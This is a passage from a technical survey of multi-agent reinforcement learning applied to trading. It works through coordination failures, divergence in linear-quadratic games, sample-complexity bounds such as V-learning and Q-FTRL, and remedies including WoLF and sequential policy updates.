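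The learners never take the last step, from 7 to 11, because A earns −30 if it switches to a0 alone. If B's only other choice were b1, A would prefer a0 only if B chose b0 more than about 77% of the time, and B has the same reason to wait for A.

Claus and Boutilier state a convergence theorem for repeated games with a common reward. If the usual conditions for Q-learning hold and the total probability of exploring decays to zero, then the probability that the agents play an equilibrium approaches 1. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they play.

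Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed the partner's actions and kept a separate estimate for every joint action. These agents could see that a payoff of 11 was available, but they still rated each of their own actions by its average payoff against the partner's past choices, and they performed much like independent learners.

A second game shows how large a penalty has to be before it misleads the agents. They receive a reward of 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, 2 if both choose the middle one, and a penalty k if one chooses the first and the other the third. All other combinations give 0. With a partner that chooses at random, the average reward is (10 + k)/3 for the first and third actions and 2/3 for the middle one, so the middle action looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100, the agents almost always settled on the middle action. With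 penalties closer to zero, chance variation in the early rounds more often led them to the reward of 10.

Smaller steps would not help in either game, because the averages themselves point the wrong way.

### An internal transfer that slows learning

Own rewards can cause a different problem even when the only equilibrium is also the best outcome for the firm. In this constructed example, two desks hold positions that differ from their targets by x and y. The firm's accounts also transfer an amount xy from the second desk to the first, so the desks' rewards are

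u₁ = −0.05x² + xy

u₂ = −0.05y² − xy

The transfer cancels out of the firm's total, −0.05(x² + y²), which is highest when both positions are on target. Similar transfers arise when desks share accounts, as in Lejmi's market-making desk.

The first desk's best response is x = 10y and the second's is y = −10x. Both hold only at x = y = 0, so the only Nash equilibrium is also the firm's best outcome, though the desks may not reach it.

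With a step size of η, each desk moves along the slope of its own reward, −0.1x + y for the first and −0.1y − x for the second. In matrix form, one simultaneous update is

| | from x | from y |
|---|---|---|
| **new x** | 1 − 0.1η | η |
| **new y** | −η | 1 − 0.1η |

The diagonal entries pull both positions towards zero. The other two entries turn the pair (x, y) around zero, because the first desk wants its position to have the same sign as the second's, while the second wants the opposite. Each update multiplies x² + y² by

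(1 − 0.1η)² + η² = 1 − 0.2η + 1.01η²

At η = 0.5 this factor is 1.1525. Starting from x = y = 1, the desks move to 1.45 and 0.45, and the firm's loss rises from 0.1 to about 0.115. It keeps growing by 15% at every update.

The factor is below 1 only if η is less than about 0.198. It is lowest at η = 0.1/1.01, or about 0.099, where it equals 1/1.01. At this η, the distance from the equilibrium, √(x² + y²), shrinks by about 0.5% per update and halves in about 139 updates.

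If both desks receive the firm's total instead, the transfer disappears from both slopes, which become −0.1x and −0.1y. A step size of 10 now takes both positions to zero in one update.

A firm could also give each desk its own reward plus a fraction w of the other's. The transfer then enters the slopes with weight 1 − w.

| Weight on the other desk's reward | Largest step that converges | Best step | Updates to halve the error |
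|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.099 | 139 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 (common reward) | 20 | 10 | solved in one |

Most of the gain comes from being able to take larger steps. At the old step size of 0.099, halving the error with a common reward would still take about 70 updates.

Taking turns also helps. If the second desk responds to the first desk's new position rather than its old one, the positions converge with a step size of 0.5, and the error halves in about 14 rounds. But if each desk moves all the way to its best response, the positions still diverge, because the first desk moves to 10 times the second's position and the second then moves to −10 times the first's new position.

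Learning is slow here because the transfer is large compared with the desks' own costs. If the transfer were a tenth of the size, two updates would halve the error even without shared rewards. The example also assumes that both desks know their slopes exactly. When they must estimate the slopes from trading results, the other desk's results add noise to each estimate, which offsets part of the gain from sharing rewards.

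### Linear-quadratic games

A linear-quadratic game has the same ingredients as the transfer example, with a state that changes over time. For two agents, the state z evolves as

z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

where u₁ and u₂ are the agents' actions and the matrices A, B₁ and B₂ are fixed. Agent i tries to minimise the expected sum over time of

zᵀQᵢz + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ

which penalises the squares of the state and of its own action. Each agent's policy is a matrix Kᵢ, with uᵢ = −Kᵢz.

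Standard models of execution have this form. The state can list the shares that each seller still holds and how far their trades have moved the price, and the action is the number of shares to trade. If price impact is proportional to the quantity traded, the state changes linearly and the cost of a trade grows with the square of its size. A squared penalty on the remaining shares represents the risk of holding them. A seller whose policy is a single number might trade 30% of its remaining shares at every step. Realistic models also include the cost of trading at a price that earlier trades have moved, which adds products of state and action to the total cost.

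Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, first prove a reassuring result. If every agent's gradient is zero at some set of stable policies, those policies are a Nash equilibrium. Agent i's gradient is

2(RᵢKᵢ − BᵢᵀPᵢĀ)Σ

Here Ā describes how the state evolves under all the agents' policies, Pᵢ gives agent i's future cost from each state, and Σ summarises the states visited. If the starting states vary in every direction, Σ is invertible, so the gradient can be zero only if the bracketed term is zero.

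When the partner's policy is fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent control problem, for which a zero bracket is known to identify the best policy. The same applies to each agent, so none can gain by changing its own policy alone. Exact gradient learners in these games therefore cannot stop at a point where one of them could still improve in this way.

The learners may never settle, because the equilibrium can repel them. Near an equilibrium, a matrix again describes how small displacements develop. Since the agents here reduce costs, a displacement grows if its eigenvalue has a negative real part. In one of Mazumdar and colleagues' games, the eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With their step size of 0.05, a displacement in the direction with eigenvalue −0.21 grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 1.0105 per update and doubles in about 66 updates.

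An equilibrium that attracts in some directions and repels in others is a saddle point. The even-odds equilibrium in the venue game is also a saddle point: traders who are exactly alike move toward it, but any difference between them grows. Leaving the saddle in that game led to a better equilibrium, but a linear-quadratic game may have no other equilibrium.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium is a saddle, agents that start at random positions near it will almost surely fail to converge to it. Smaller steps do not help, because updates near a saddle push the agents away from it along at least one direction, whatever the step size. In the transfer example, divergence comes from overshooting, so the equilibrium attracts from every direction if the steps are small enough.

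To see how often this happens, they generated games with two agents, a two-dimensional state and two policy parameters per agent. For each setting of the costs and of the second agent's influence on the state, they drew 1,000 random matrices A. The equilibrium they computed was a saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, depending on the setting.

They report saddles in at least 5% of cases in every setting they tried where b, the second agent's direct effect on the first part of the state, was zero. They also report none when they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5 with the other parameters fixed. These reports appear to conflict, because the second range includes b = 0 at cost settings that the first also covers. The evidence shows that saddles are easy to find in small games, but the percentages come from one way of drawing random matrices and are weak evidence of how common saddles are in markets.

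In two of the games with saddles, Mazumdar and colleagues started both agents close to the equilibrium and let them learn. The policies moved away and entered a limit cycle, a closed loop that they repeated. Different starting points led to the same loop. The average of the policies over time was not an equilibrium either, so a firm could not fix this by deploying the average policy. The agents' average payoffs also did not necessarily match those at the equilibrium.

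### Conditions under which gradient learners converge

Convergence is easier to prove when the agents are directly opposed. In a zero-sum linear-quadratic game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium can be a saddle of the learning process. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gives three methods that are guaranteed to reach equilibrium. These methods nest one agent's updates inside the other's, whereas the agents in Mazumdar and colleagues' experiments update simultaneously.

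Two execution agents rarely have directly opposed interests, since both lose when the price falls. *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium in N-player General-sum LQ Games* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) covers games with any mixture of interests. It proves that the natural policy gradient converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. This method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix summarising the states visited, which enlarges the update in directions where the state varies little.

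The theorem applies to tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, as execution tasks do, and allows the policy to differ from step to step. The equilibrium must be unique. Random noise must also disturb the state, and the amount required rises with the number of agents, the number of steps and the strength of each agent's influence. Hambly and colleagues give two numerical examples in which the noise condition holds, but one lasts only two steps and the other only one. In their experiments, the method converged even with less noise than the theorem requires.

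They suggest that noise helps agents escape the traps that Mazumdar and colleagues found. When the agents know the model, however, the noise cancels out of the natural gradient, because it enters the ordinary gradient only through the matrix of visited states, and the natural gradient multiplies by the inverse of that matrix. The same starting policies and step size therefore produce the same sequence of policies at any noise level. Noise can still matter when agents estimate gradients from data, because they learn little about states they never visit.

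The rescaling may explain more of the difference. Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, reran one of the two cycling games with no noise and no deadline. From a start near the equilibrium, the natural policy gradient converged with a step size of 0.1, but it failed when they did not choose the step size carefully. They say that the general convergence of gradient methods in these games is still not fully understood. Their result shows that this game's cycle depends on the learning rule as well as on the payoffs, but one successful start does not show that rescaling works in general.

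Similarity between the agents also helps. *Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games* (2020) studies identical agents that affect one another only through the group's aggregate state and action. In its simulation with 100 agents, both the plain and the natural gradient reached the equilibrium, and the natural gradient did so faster. Hambly and colleagues explain that the game's structure reduces the convergence proof to the single-agent case.

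Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, allow the agents to differ and measure how much the differences matter. Each agent in their model controls and observes only its own state, such as its position, but its costs may depend on everyone's positions. For each pair of agents, they compare the weights that the two agents' costs put on the product of their positions. They then add up each agent's mismatches with all the others, and the asymmetry C is the largest of these totals.

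If the asymmetry C is zero, the game has an exact potential, and independent gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate. Otherwise, they converge to policies from which no agent can gain more than order N·C² by changing its own policy alone, where N is the number of agents. Halving C cuts this bound to a quarter.

Their theorem does not cover the transfer example, where costs can be negative without limit, but the same measure describes what went wrong there. The product xy enters the two rewards with weights 1 and −1. Adding 0.3 of the other desk's reward to each changes the weights to 0.7 and −0.7, and a common reward makes both weights zero.

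Plank and Zhang tested ten agents on symmetric networks and on random networks where one agent could care about another's position without the reverse being true. In both cases the policies approached the exact equilibrium until errors from random sampling dominated, so the bound is pessimistic for these games. The tests were favourable in that every cost function penalised the distance between agents' positions. No agent gained by moving away as another approached, which was the incentive that made the two desks circle.

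A common reward removes this asymmetry, but a cooperative linear-quadratic problem can still be hard if each agent's state depends on the others' states and each agent sees only part of the system. Liu, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, review results for agents that share one cost under these conditions. Gradient methods find the best policy when the agents have full information, but finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when they have only local information. The policies that keep the system stable can also form many separate regions, and agents that improve their policies in small steps cannot cross between them. If the agents start in the wrong region, they may settle on policies far worse than the best that local information allows.

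Liu and colleagues let some agents observe others' actions before choosing their own. This can make the best full-information policy available to the team again. However, the gradient process may then fail to converge unless the designer penalizes agents for responding strongly to one another's actions.

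## Theorems on how learning costs grow with agents and dimension

Learners that converge may still need more data than any market or simulator can supply. The amount grows with the number of states, because an agent has to learn what to do in each one. An order book with ten price levels and ten possible order sizes at each has 10¹⁰ states, even for a lone trader. The amount can also grow with the number of joint actions, and it grows with noise. Partners' random choices change an agent's reward, so the agent needs more samples to find the effect of its own action. This noise is present even in a game with one state and two actions per agent.

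### Counting joint actions

Lejmi's quoter and risk manager have 378 joint actions, few enough for a program to keep a value estimate for each. Ten agents, each with the quoter's 18 actions, would have 18¹⁰ joint actions, about 3.6 trillion. Trying each one once in a single state would take 41 days at a million trials a second.

If each of the ten agents chooses from its own list, their networks need only 180 outputs in total, but the agents can no longer correlate their choices. In the earlier venue game, a joint policy could always earn 1 by picking "first trader to A, second to B" or the reverse with equal probability. Two traders who each independently pick a venue with equal probability end up at the same one half the time.

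The traders can still earn 1 every time by settling on fixed roles. In any game with a common reward and a fully visible state, some combination of fixed actions is at least as good as any random draw, so separate outputs can represent a best policy. Finding that policy is hard because an agent that rates only its own actions averages over what its partner does, which is how the −30 penalties hid the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. Factorised value estimates and mean-field methods keep some information about partners without a full joint table.

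### Noise from partners

Policy-gradient learners estimate the gradient of expected reward from sampled play. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the chance that a one-sample estimate points in the right direction halves with each added agent. The example has one state, in which each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every agent receives 1 if all of them choose 1, and 0 otherwise. An estimate points in the right direction if its inner product with the true gradient is positive, so that a small enough step along it raises the expected reward.

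Let θᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses 1. The expected reward is the product of all the θᵢ, so at one half its slope in each θᵢ is (½)ᴺ⁻¹, which is positive. The sampled gradient for agent i is the reward R times the slope of the log-probability of the action it took:

R · [aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ)] = 2R(2aᵢ − 1) at θᵢ = ½

If all agents choose 1, the sample equals 2 for each of them. Otherwise R is 0, so the sample is too. The chance of a useful sample is therefore (½)ᴺ, or one in 8 for three agents, one in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty.

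The other samples leave the policies unchanged rather than moving them in the wrong direction. Lowe and colleagues use the reward above in their proof, but their formal statement uses a slightly different one, which is 1 whenever all the actions match. The difference matters because, with the matching reward, the pulls towards "all 1" and "all 0" cancel at one half, so the true gradient is zero and no sample can have a positive inner product with it. For two agents, this is the even-odds saddle point of the venue game with one trader's labels swapped.

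The halving also depends on a reward that pays nothing for partial success. Suppose instead that the team earns one point for each agent that picks the better of two venues. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i picks the better venue and −1 if it does not, again at even odds. The agents subtract the average reward, N/2, before computing the gradient. Such a subtraction is called a baseline, and it does not change the gradient's average. The sample for agent i becomes

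gᵢ = xᵢ(x₁ + … + x_N) = 1 + Σ xᵢxⱼ

with the last sum running over the partners j. The 1 is the correct slope. Each partner adds a term that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the variance is N − 1. With 101 agents, the standard deviation is ten times the slope, and averaging over 100 episodes only brings the error down to the size of the slope itself. The cost of the noise is linear in the number of agents here, rather than exponential.

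Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a linear bound for Markov games with a common reward. They compare a gradient that uses the value of the joint action with one that uses the value of the agent's own action, averaged over what the partners might do. The joint-action version has extra variance of at most

(N − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε is the most that one agent's action can change the value compared with its average action, B is the largest slope of the log-probability, and γ is the discount factor. In the example with the better venue, the own-action version always gives exactly 1, and the joint-action version has the full extra variance of N − 1.

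Kuba and colleagues assume that both critics are exact, so their result does not necessarily contradict Lowe and colleagues, who say that a central critic reduces variance. In practice an agent has to learn its critic from results, which is harder when the critic takes only the agent's own action as input, because the same action is followed by different rewards. A central critic is easier to learn but adds the partners' randomness to the gradient.

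A counterfactual baseline removes most of that randomness. The agent subtracts the average value over its own possible actions from the value of the joint action, holding its partners' actions fixed. In the venue example the result is always 1. Kuba and colleagues prove that this removes the factor N − 1 from the bound, although the agent's own exploration still adds variance. They also derive the baseline with the lowest variance, which puts more weight on actions the agent rarely takes. In a small example with action probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100, the variance is 1,015 with the counterfactual baseline and 673 with the optimal one.

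*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured how gradient variance grows in a congestion game where each of N agents assigns one unit of demand to one of N resources. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, slightly faster than in proportion to the number of agents. Yang and Liu's remedy adds a second gradient that pulls the system towards a reference state from an engineering model, such as an even load across servers. The variance of this second gradient levelled off at about 2.

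Yang and Liu prove that the best mix of the two gradients has bounded variance, provided that the reference does not depend on the learned policies and that moving towards it always improves performance. As N grows, however, the best mix puts almost all its weight on the reference. For 100 agents or more, they fix the reference's weight at 0.9, which reduces the variance to a hundredth of its original value, but the variance still grows with N. A trading firm could take its reference from a standard model of execution costs, but a schedule that suits a calm market may steer the agents in the wrong direction when orders disappear from the book.

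### Lower bounds on rounds and planning

However well the agents estimate their gradients, uncoupled learning can need exponentially many rounds to reach a Nash equilibrium. This result comes from Babichenko and Rubinstein's *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, which considers n agents with two actions each. Every agent knows its own payoffs and sees what the others do, so one round reveals at most n bits, one per agent. If the agents must exchange 2ᶜⁿ bits to find an equilibrium, they need at least 2ᶜⁿ/n rounds.

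Babichenko and Rubinstein prove that some games do require this many bits, for a fixed c above zero, even if the agents need only get within a fixed distance ε of equilibrium and a small fraction of them may act arbitrarily. They hide the end of a path in a graph with exponentially many points, then build a game in which any approximate equilibrium reveals that end. Unlike the PPAD results, theirs doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes only polynomial communication when each agent has a fixed number of actions, so a large number of agents does not by itself cause the difficulty.

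Each agent's payoff in these games can depend on all 2ⁿ combinations of actions. In a market where a trader's price depends only on its own order and the total volume, the payoffs have a much shorter description, and the theorem does not show that learning requires exponential resources there.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) reports the same obstacle for samples, whose number scales with the size of the largest action set raised to the power of the number of agents. It studies agents that copy recorded equilibrium play instead of searching for an equilibrium themselves. These agents have nothing to copy in states missing from the recordings. In one example, the agent has no data for one state, acts at random there, and loses 5.5 to an opponent that exploits this. A single observation of the state would correct the policy, but if the state occurs in one run out of 1,000,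 observing it takes 1,000 runs on average.

Partial information makes cooperation hard even when the agents have nothing to learn. Bernstein and co-authors proved in 2002 that planning over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete for two agents with a common reward, a known model and different observations. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no method can solve all such planning problems quickly.

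In Amato's five-step task, one agent has 2³¹ possible policies, so two agents have 2⁶² possible pairs, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. A lone trader can summarize what it has seen as a probability for each hidden state of the market, but two traders who have seen different orders go through cannot share one such summary, because each trader's best action also depends on what the other has seen.

### V-learning

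If all agents see the full state, they can avoid the joint table. In V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, developed for this purpose, agents never estimate the value of a joint action. The game has S states and lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For every state s and step h, each agent stores one value V_h(s), a count of its visits and a policy. It starts with the highest total reward still possible and with equal probabilities for its actions. At each step, the agent then does the following:

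1. It draws an action from its policy, receives a reward r and observes the next state s′.
2. It updates its value to V_h(s) ← (1 − α)V_h(s) + α[r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β], capped at the highest total still possible. On the t-th visit, α is (H + 1)/(H + t). The bonus β shrinks with more visits and keeps estimates high in states that the agent hardly knows.
3. It computes a loss for the action, [H − r − V_{h+1}(s′)]/H, and passes it to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities for that state and step.

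With H = 10, α is 0.55 on the tenth visit, while a plain average would give the new observation a weight of 0.1. Old observations lose weight quickly, which is useful because they rest on poor estimates of later values and on policies that the partners have since changed.

The bandit algorithm has to be adversarial, meaning that its regret stays low however the losses change over time. Q-learning loses its guarantee when a partner learns, but an adversarial bandit already allows for that. The agents can therefore all run V-learning independently, without observing one another's actions. Jin and colleagues prove that they reach a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε after a number of episodes proportional to

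H⁵SA / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions of the agent with the longest list.

Each bandit compares only its own agent's Aᵢ actions, not joint actions, so the product of the agents' action counts does not appear. A bandit's average regret after t visits is about √(HAᵢ/t), so the number of visits it needs grows in proportion to Aᵢ. Each episode gives every agent an observation, so the agents learn in parallel, and the one with the most actions takes the longest.

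For an execution task with ten one-minute decisions, 100 states, 18 actions and an ε of 0.5 out of a possible total of 10, the bound is still 10⁵ × 100 × 18 × 4 = 720 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. One stock provides 39 ten-minute episodes per trading day, so collecting that many would take over 70,000 years, and the agents would have to train in a fast simulator instead. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 32. The best known lower bound has H³ in place of H⁵, which makes it a hundred times smaller in this example.

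### The price of learning separately

The guarantee covers a policy built from those the agents used during training, not their final policies. To run it, the agents draw a past episode at random. At each step, they pick an earlier visit to the current state, use the policy they had at that visit, and continue from that episode. All agents use the same random seed, so they pick the same episodes and visits. A firm can easily give its own traders a shared seed, but rival firms would have to agree on one.

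The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that uses the seed to work out which episode its partner is replaying may still gain by changing its action.

V-learning can reach the stricter correlated equilibrium with a stronger bandit algorithm, but the bound then contains A² instead of A. The longer action list for Lejmi's desk has 21 actions, so A² is 441, which is more than the 378 joint actions that the method is meant to avoid.

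If one agent's gain is the other's loss, the two agents don't need the shared seed. Each can replay its own policies independently, and their joint play is close to a Nash equilibrium after the same number of episodes. This improvement doesn't extend to traders with a common reward. They are guaranteed only to get close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be a poor outcome, such as the one in Stag Hunt where both players hunt hare.

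The earlier hardness result for stationary coarse correlated equilibria does not apply to V-learning, because its policies also depend on the step and on the episode being replayed.

### Large state spaces

V-learning keeps a separate policy for every state, which is impossible for a full order book. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead have each agent describe a state and one of its own actions by d numerical features, such as the spread and the size of its order, and estimate value as a weighted sum of these features.

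The agents first collect data with a random mix of all their past policies, so that their estimates remain accurate in states that older policies reached. They then work backwards from the last step. At each step, they use low-regret learning to find an approximate equilibrium and regression to estimate its value. With m agents, the number of episodes is proportional to

d⁴H⁶m²A⁵ / ε²

This bound does not depend on the number of states, but its other factors are much larger. For two agents with 18 actions each, ten steps and 20 features, it is lower than the V-learning bound only if the game has more than about 670 billion states. An order book with twelve price levels and ten possible sizes at each level has a trillion states.

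The theorem also requires the features to fit the game. For any estimate of later value, the reward plus that later value must on average be a weighted sum of an agent's features whenever the other agents also choose their actions by weighted sums. This is hard to check for a real market. Wang and colleagues show that requiring it for all possible policies would be too strict, since only games with a small number of relevant states would qualify. They also give a method with weaker requirements that applies to linear-quadratic games, but its guarantee covers only deviations to policies from a list chosen in advance. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) applies linear features to robust games, in which agents prepare for the worst case among several possible models.

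Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, looked for a general measure of how much data a class of games requires. Their upper and lower bounds are further apart than the best ones for a single agent, and they prove that no reasonable measure can close the gap, even if one program controls all the agents. They also prove that learning in these games is equivalent to single-agent learning with hidden rewards. To recognise an equilibrium, the learner must know what each agent would gain by deviating, which it cannot observe directly from ordinary play.

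### Bounds from 2026

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds for learners with a simulator that can start from any state with any joint action. The most direct method samples every joint action in every state, builds a model of the game and solves it. It needs a number of samples proportional to SH⁴/ε² times the product of the sizes of the agents' action lists. Q-FTRL chooses adaptively what to sample, and its bound has the sum of those sizes in place of the product.

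The table shows only the part of each bound that depends on the action lists.

| Method | Equilibrium | Growth | Quoter and risk manager | Ten quoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of all joint actions | Nash or coarse correlated | product | 378 | 3.6 trillion |
| Q-FTRL | coarse correlated | sum | 39 | 180 |
| V-learning | coarse correlated | largest | 21 | 18 |
| V-learning | correlated | largest, squared | 441 | 324 |

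The bounds for V-learning and Q-FTRL cannot be compared directly, because V-learning's counts episodes of H steps and Q-FTRL's counts single samples. In single samples, V-learning's bound scales with H⁶ times the size of the largest action list, and Q-FTRL's with H⁴ times the sum of the list sizes. For ten quoters and ten steps, Q-FTRL's bound is therefore a tenth of V-learning's. V-learning has the lower bound only if the number of similar agents exceeds H². However, it learns from ordinary play, while Q-FTRL needs samples from chosen states, which a live market cannot provide.

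Chen and colleagues prove that no method for finding either a Nash or a coarse correlated equilibrium can do better than H⁴S/ε² times the largest list, and they conjecture that some method can match this bound. For correlated equilibria, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) gives a bound for agents that use only their local histories. Like the 2021 V-learning bound, it is proportional to the number of states, the square of the largest list and the fifth power of the number of steps.

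## Surveyed remedies for partners that keep changing, and their tests

Surveys of multi-agent reinforcement learning differ on what a remedy for non-stationarity should achieve. One goal is stability, meaning that an agent's policy eventually stops changing. Another is adaptation, meaning that the agent keeps performing well while its partners change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) argues for both, because a stable agent gives its partners a steadier target but still has to respond when they behave unpredictably. Since no algorithm can be both perfectly stable and perfectly adaptive, the survey recommends guaranteed limits on how far an algorithm falls short of each goal.

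*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) puts more weight on adaptation, and treats learning a best response to agents that may be changing as the key challenge. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives more attention to methods that stabilise training. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) argues that most methods handle non-stationarity only during training. A trading firm needs both stable training and adaptation, since a policy that settled in a simulator may meet new competitors in the market. Even if the firm keeps its policy fixed, its expected return changes whenever the others update, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally.

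The surveys also disagree about what counts as a remedy. In fictitious play, an agent plays the best response to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. Buşoniu and colleagues class this as tracking the partner, while Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as ignoring non-stationarity, because the agent assumes its partner's policy is fixed. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists central training, partner models and information exchange as remedies. *XP-MARL* (2024) adds sequential learning and different learning speeds, and even counts independent learning as a promising approach.

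Methods also differ in the information they need. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish four levels: an agent's own rewards, its partners' actions, its partners' rewards, and complete knowledge of the reward functions from the start. A trading firm knows its own rewards. It also sees orders in the book, but public feeds usually do not identify who placed them, and rivals keep their profits and objectives private. Agents within one firm can share their actions, rewards and reward functions with each other.

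More recent surveys include this sharing in their classifications. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) separates agents that coordinate through a server, agents that communicate directly, and agents with their own rewards in a noncooperative game. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether training and execution are central or separate.

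### Different learning speeds

The large seller and the faster trader from the earlier example keep switching between morning and afternoon in response to each other. Suppose the fast trader gains 1 when both choose the same time and loses 1 otherwise, and the seller's payoffs are the reverse. If p and q are their probabilities of trading in the morning, the fast trader's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When both follow their gradients with equal, very small steps, the pair (p, q) circles the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) forever.

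The "win or learn fast" rule, WoLF, changes the step size δ:

p ← p + δ · (slope of the agent's expected reward in p)

An agent uses a small δ when it is winning and a larger one when it is losing. It is winning if it earns more than the 0 it would get by randomising evenly.

Suppose p starts at 0.9 and q at 0.5, and the losing step is four times the winning step. Moving away from the morning puts the seller ahead, so q falls slowly while p falls quickly. When p reaches 0.5, q is only down to 0.3. The fast trader then starts to win and moves slowly, while the seller is losing and moves quickly, so q is back at 0.5 by the time p reaches 0.4. The distance from equilibrium halves with each quarter turn, so the strategies spiral inward instead of circling.

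Buşoniu and colleagues report a convergence proof for two agents with two actions each, in the limit of infinitely small steps. WoLF policy hill-climbing extends the idea to Markov games. The agent raises the probability of the action with the highest value estimate and lowers the probabilities of the others. It can check whether it is winning by comparing its current policy with the average of its past ones. This version is a heuristic without a general guarantee.

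WoLF addresses the failure of agents' policies to settle. It needs only an agent's own rewards and past policies, so separate firms could use it. It does not help agents choose a better equilibrium, so the two funds in the Stag Hunt would still drift towards haste.

Another approach gives one agent a permanently lower learning rate. Cheruiyot and colleagues present the theorem behind such methods, which researchers often apply to an actor and its critic. If the ratio of the slow learner's step size to the fast learner's shrinks to zero, the fast learner has in effect finished responding each time the slow one moves. The theorem also requires the fast learner to have a unique stable resting point for each policy of the slow one.

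The two desks with the internal transfer meet this condition. If the second desk always reaches its best response, y = −10x, the first desk's slope becomes −10.1x. A step of 0.099 then takes both positions almost to zero in one update. With the same step, simultaneous learning needed 139 updates to halve the error. The chasing traders do not meet the condition, because at even odds every policy is a best response.

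Rival firms may also disagree about who should learn slowly. In the game of Chicken, a slow learner that begins by selling fast more than a third of the time makes selling slowly its partner's best response. The slow learner then earns 7 and the partner 2, so each firm would rather be the slow learner.

### Updating one agent at a time

Two agents with a common reward can undo each other's improvements when they update together. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO), which Kuba and co-authors introduced in 2022, avoid this by updating agents in sequence. All agents act for a batch of steps. The first agent then updates, and the second updates as if the batch had come from the first agent's new policy. It does so by multiplying the estimated advantage of each joint action, meaning its value above the average,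 by

π₁,new(a₁ | s) / π₁,old(a₁ | s)

In the venue game, suppose both traders choose venue A with probability 0.8, so the firm earns 0.32 on average. The first trader then lowers its probability to 0.2, which raises the average to 0.68. If the second trader made the same change based on the old data, the average would fall back to 0.32. Reweighting counts rounds in which the first trader chose A a quarter as much, and those in which it chose B four times as much. The second trader now estimates that choosing A would earn 0.8 on average and choosing B would earn 0.2, so it moves towards A.

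The improvement guarantee has the form

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ (Lᵢ − C·Dᵢ)

Lᵢ is the estimated gain from agent i's change, given earlier agents' changes. Dᵢ measures how far its policy moves, and C is a constant. An agent can always make its term zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so the common reward cannot fall if each agent maximises its term. HATRPO and HAPPO limit the policy change instead of maximising this expression exactly, and they estimate the gains from samples, so this guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

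This remedy stops agents from undoing each other's progress, but it can leave them at a poor equilibrium. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) gives an example in which two agents earn 1 if both choose A and 100 if both choose B. If only the first chooses B, they lose 100, and if only the second does, they earn 0. When both start at A, either agent would lower the reward by switching alone, so sequential improvement never reaches 100.

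Zhao and colleagues instead train a single controller, which computes a shared plan before choosing all the actions. They compared it with HAPPO and several other methods on nine tasks from StarCraft II combat, simulated robots and football, with five random seeds (separate training runs) each. The controller performed best on most tasks. Its fine-tuned versions performed best on all nine, but they had extra training because they started from an already trained controller.

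A single firm can meet the requirements of either approach because it owns all the policies and can define a common reward. Separate firms would have to disclose how their action probabilities changed after each update, and the guarantee would not apply to their own rewards.

### Models of the partner

An agent can also estimate its partner's policy directly. Buşoniu and colleagues give the simplest estimate:

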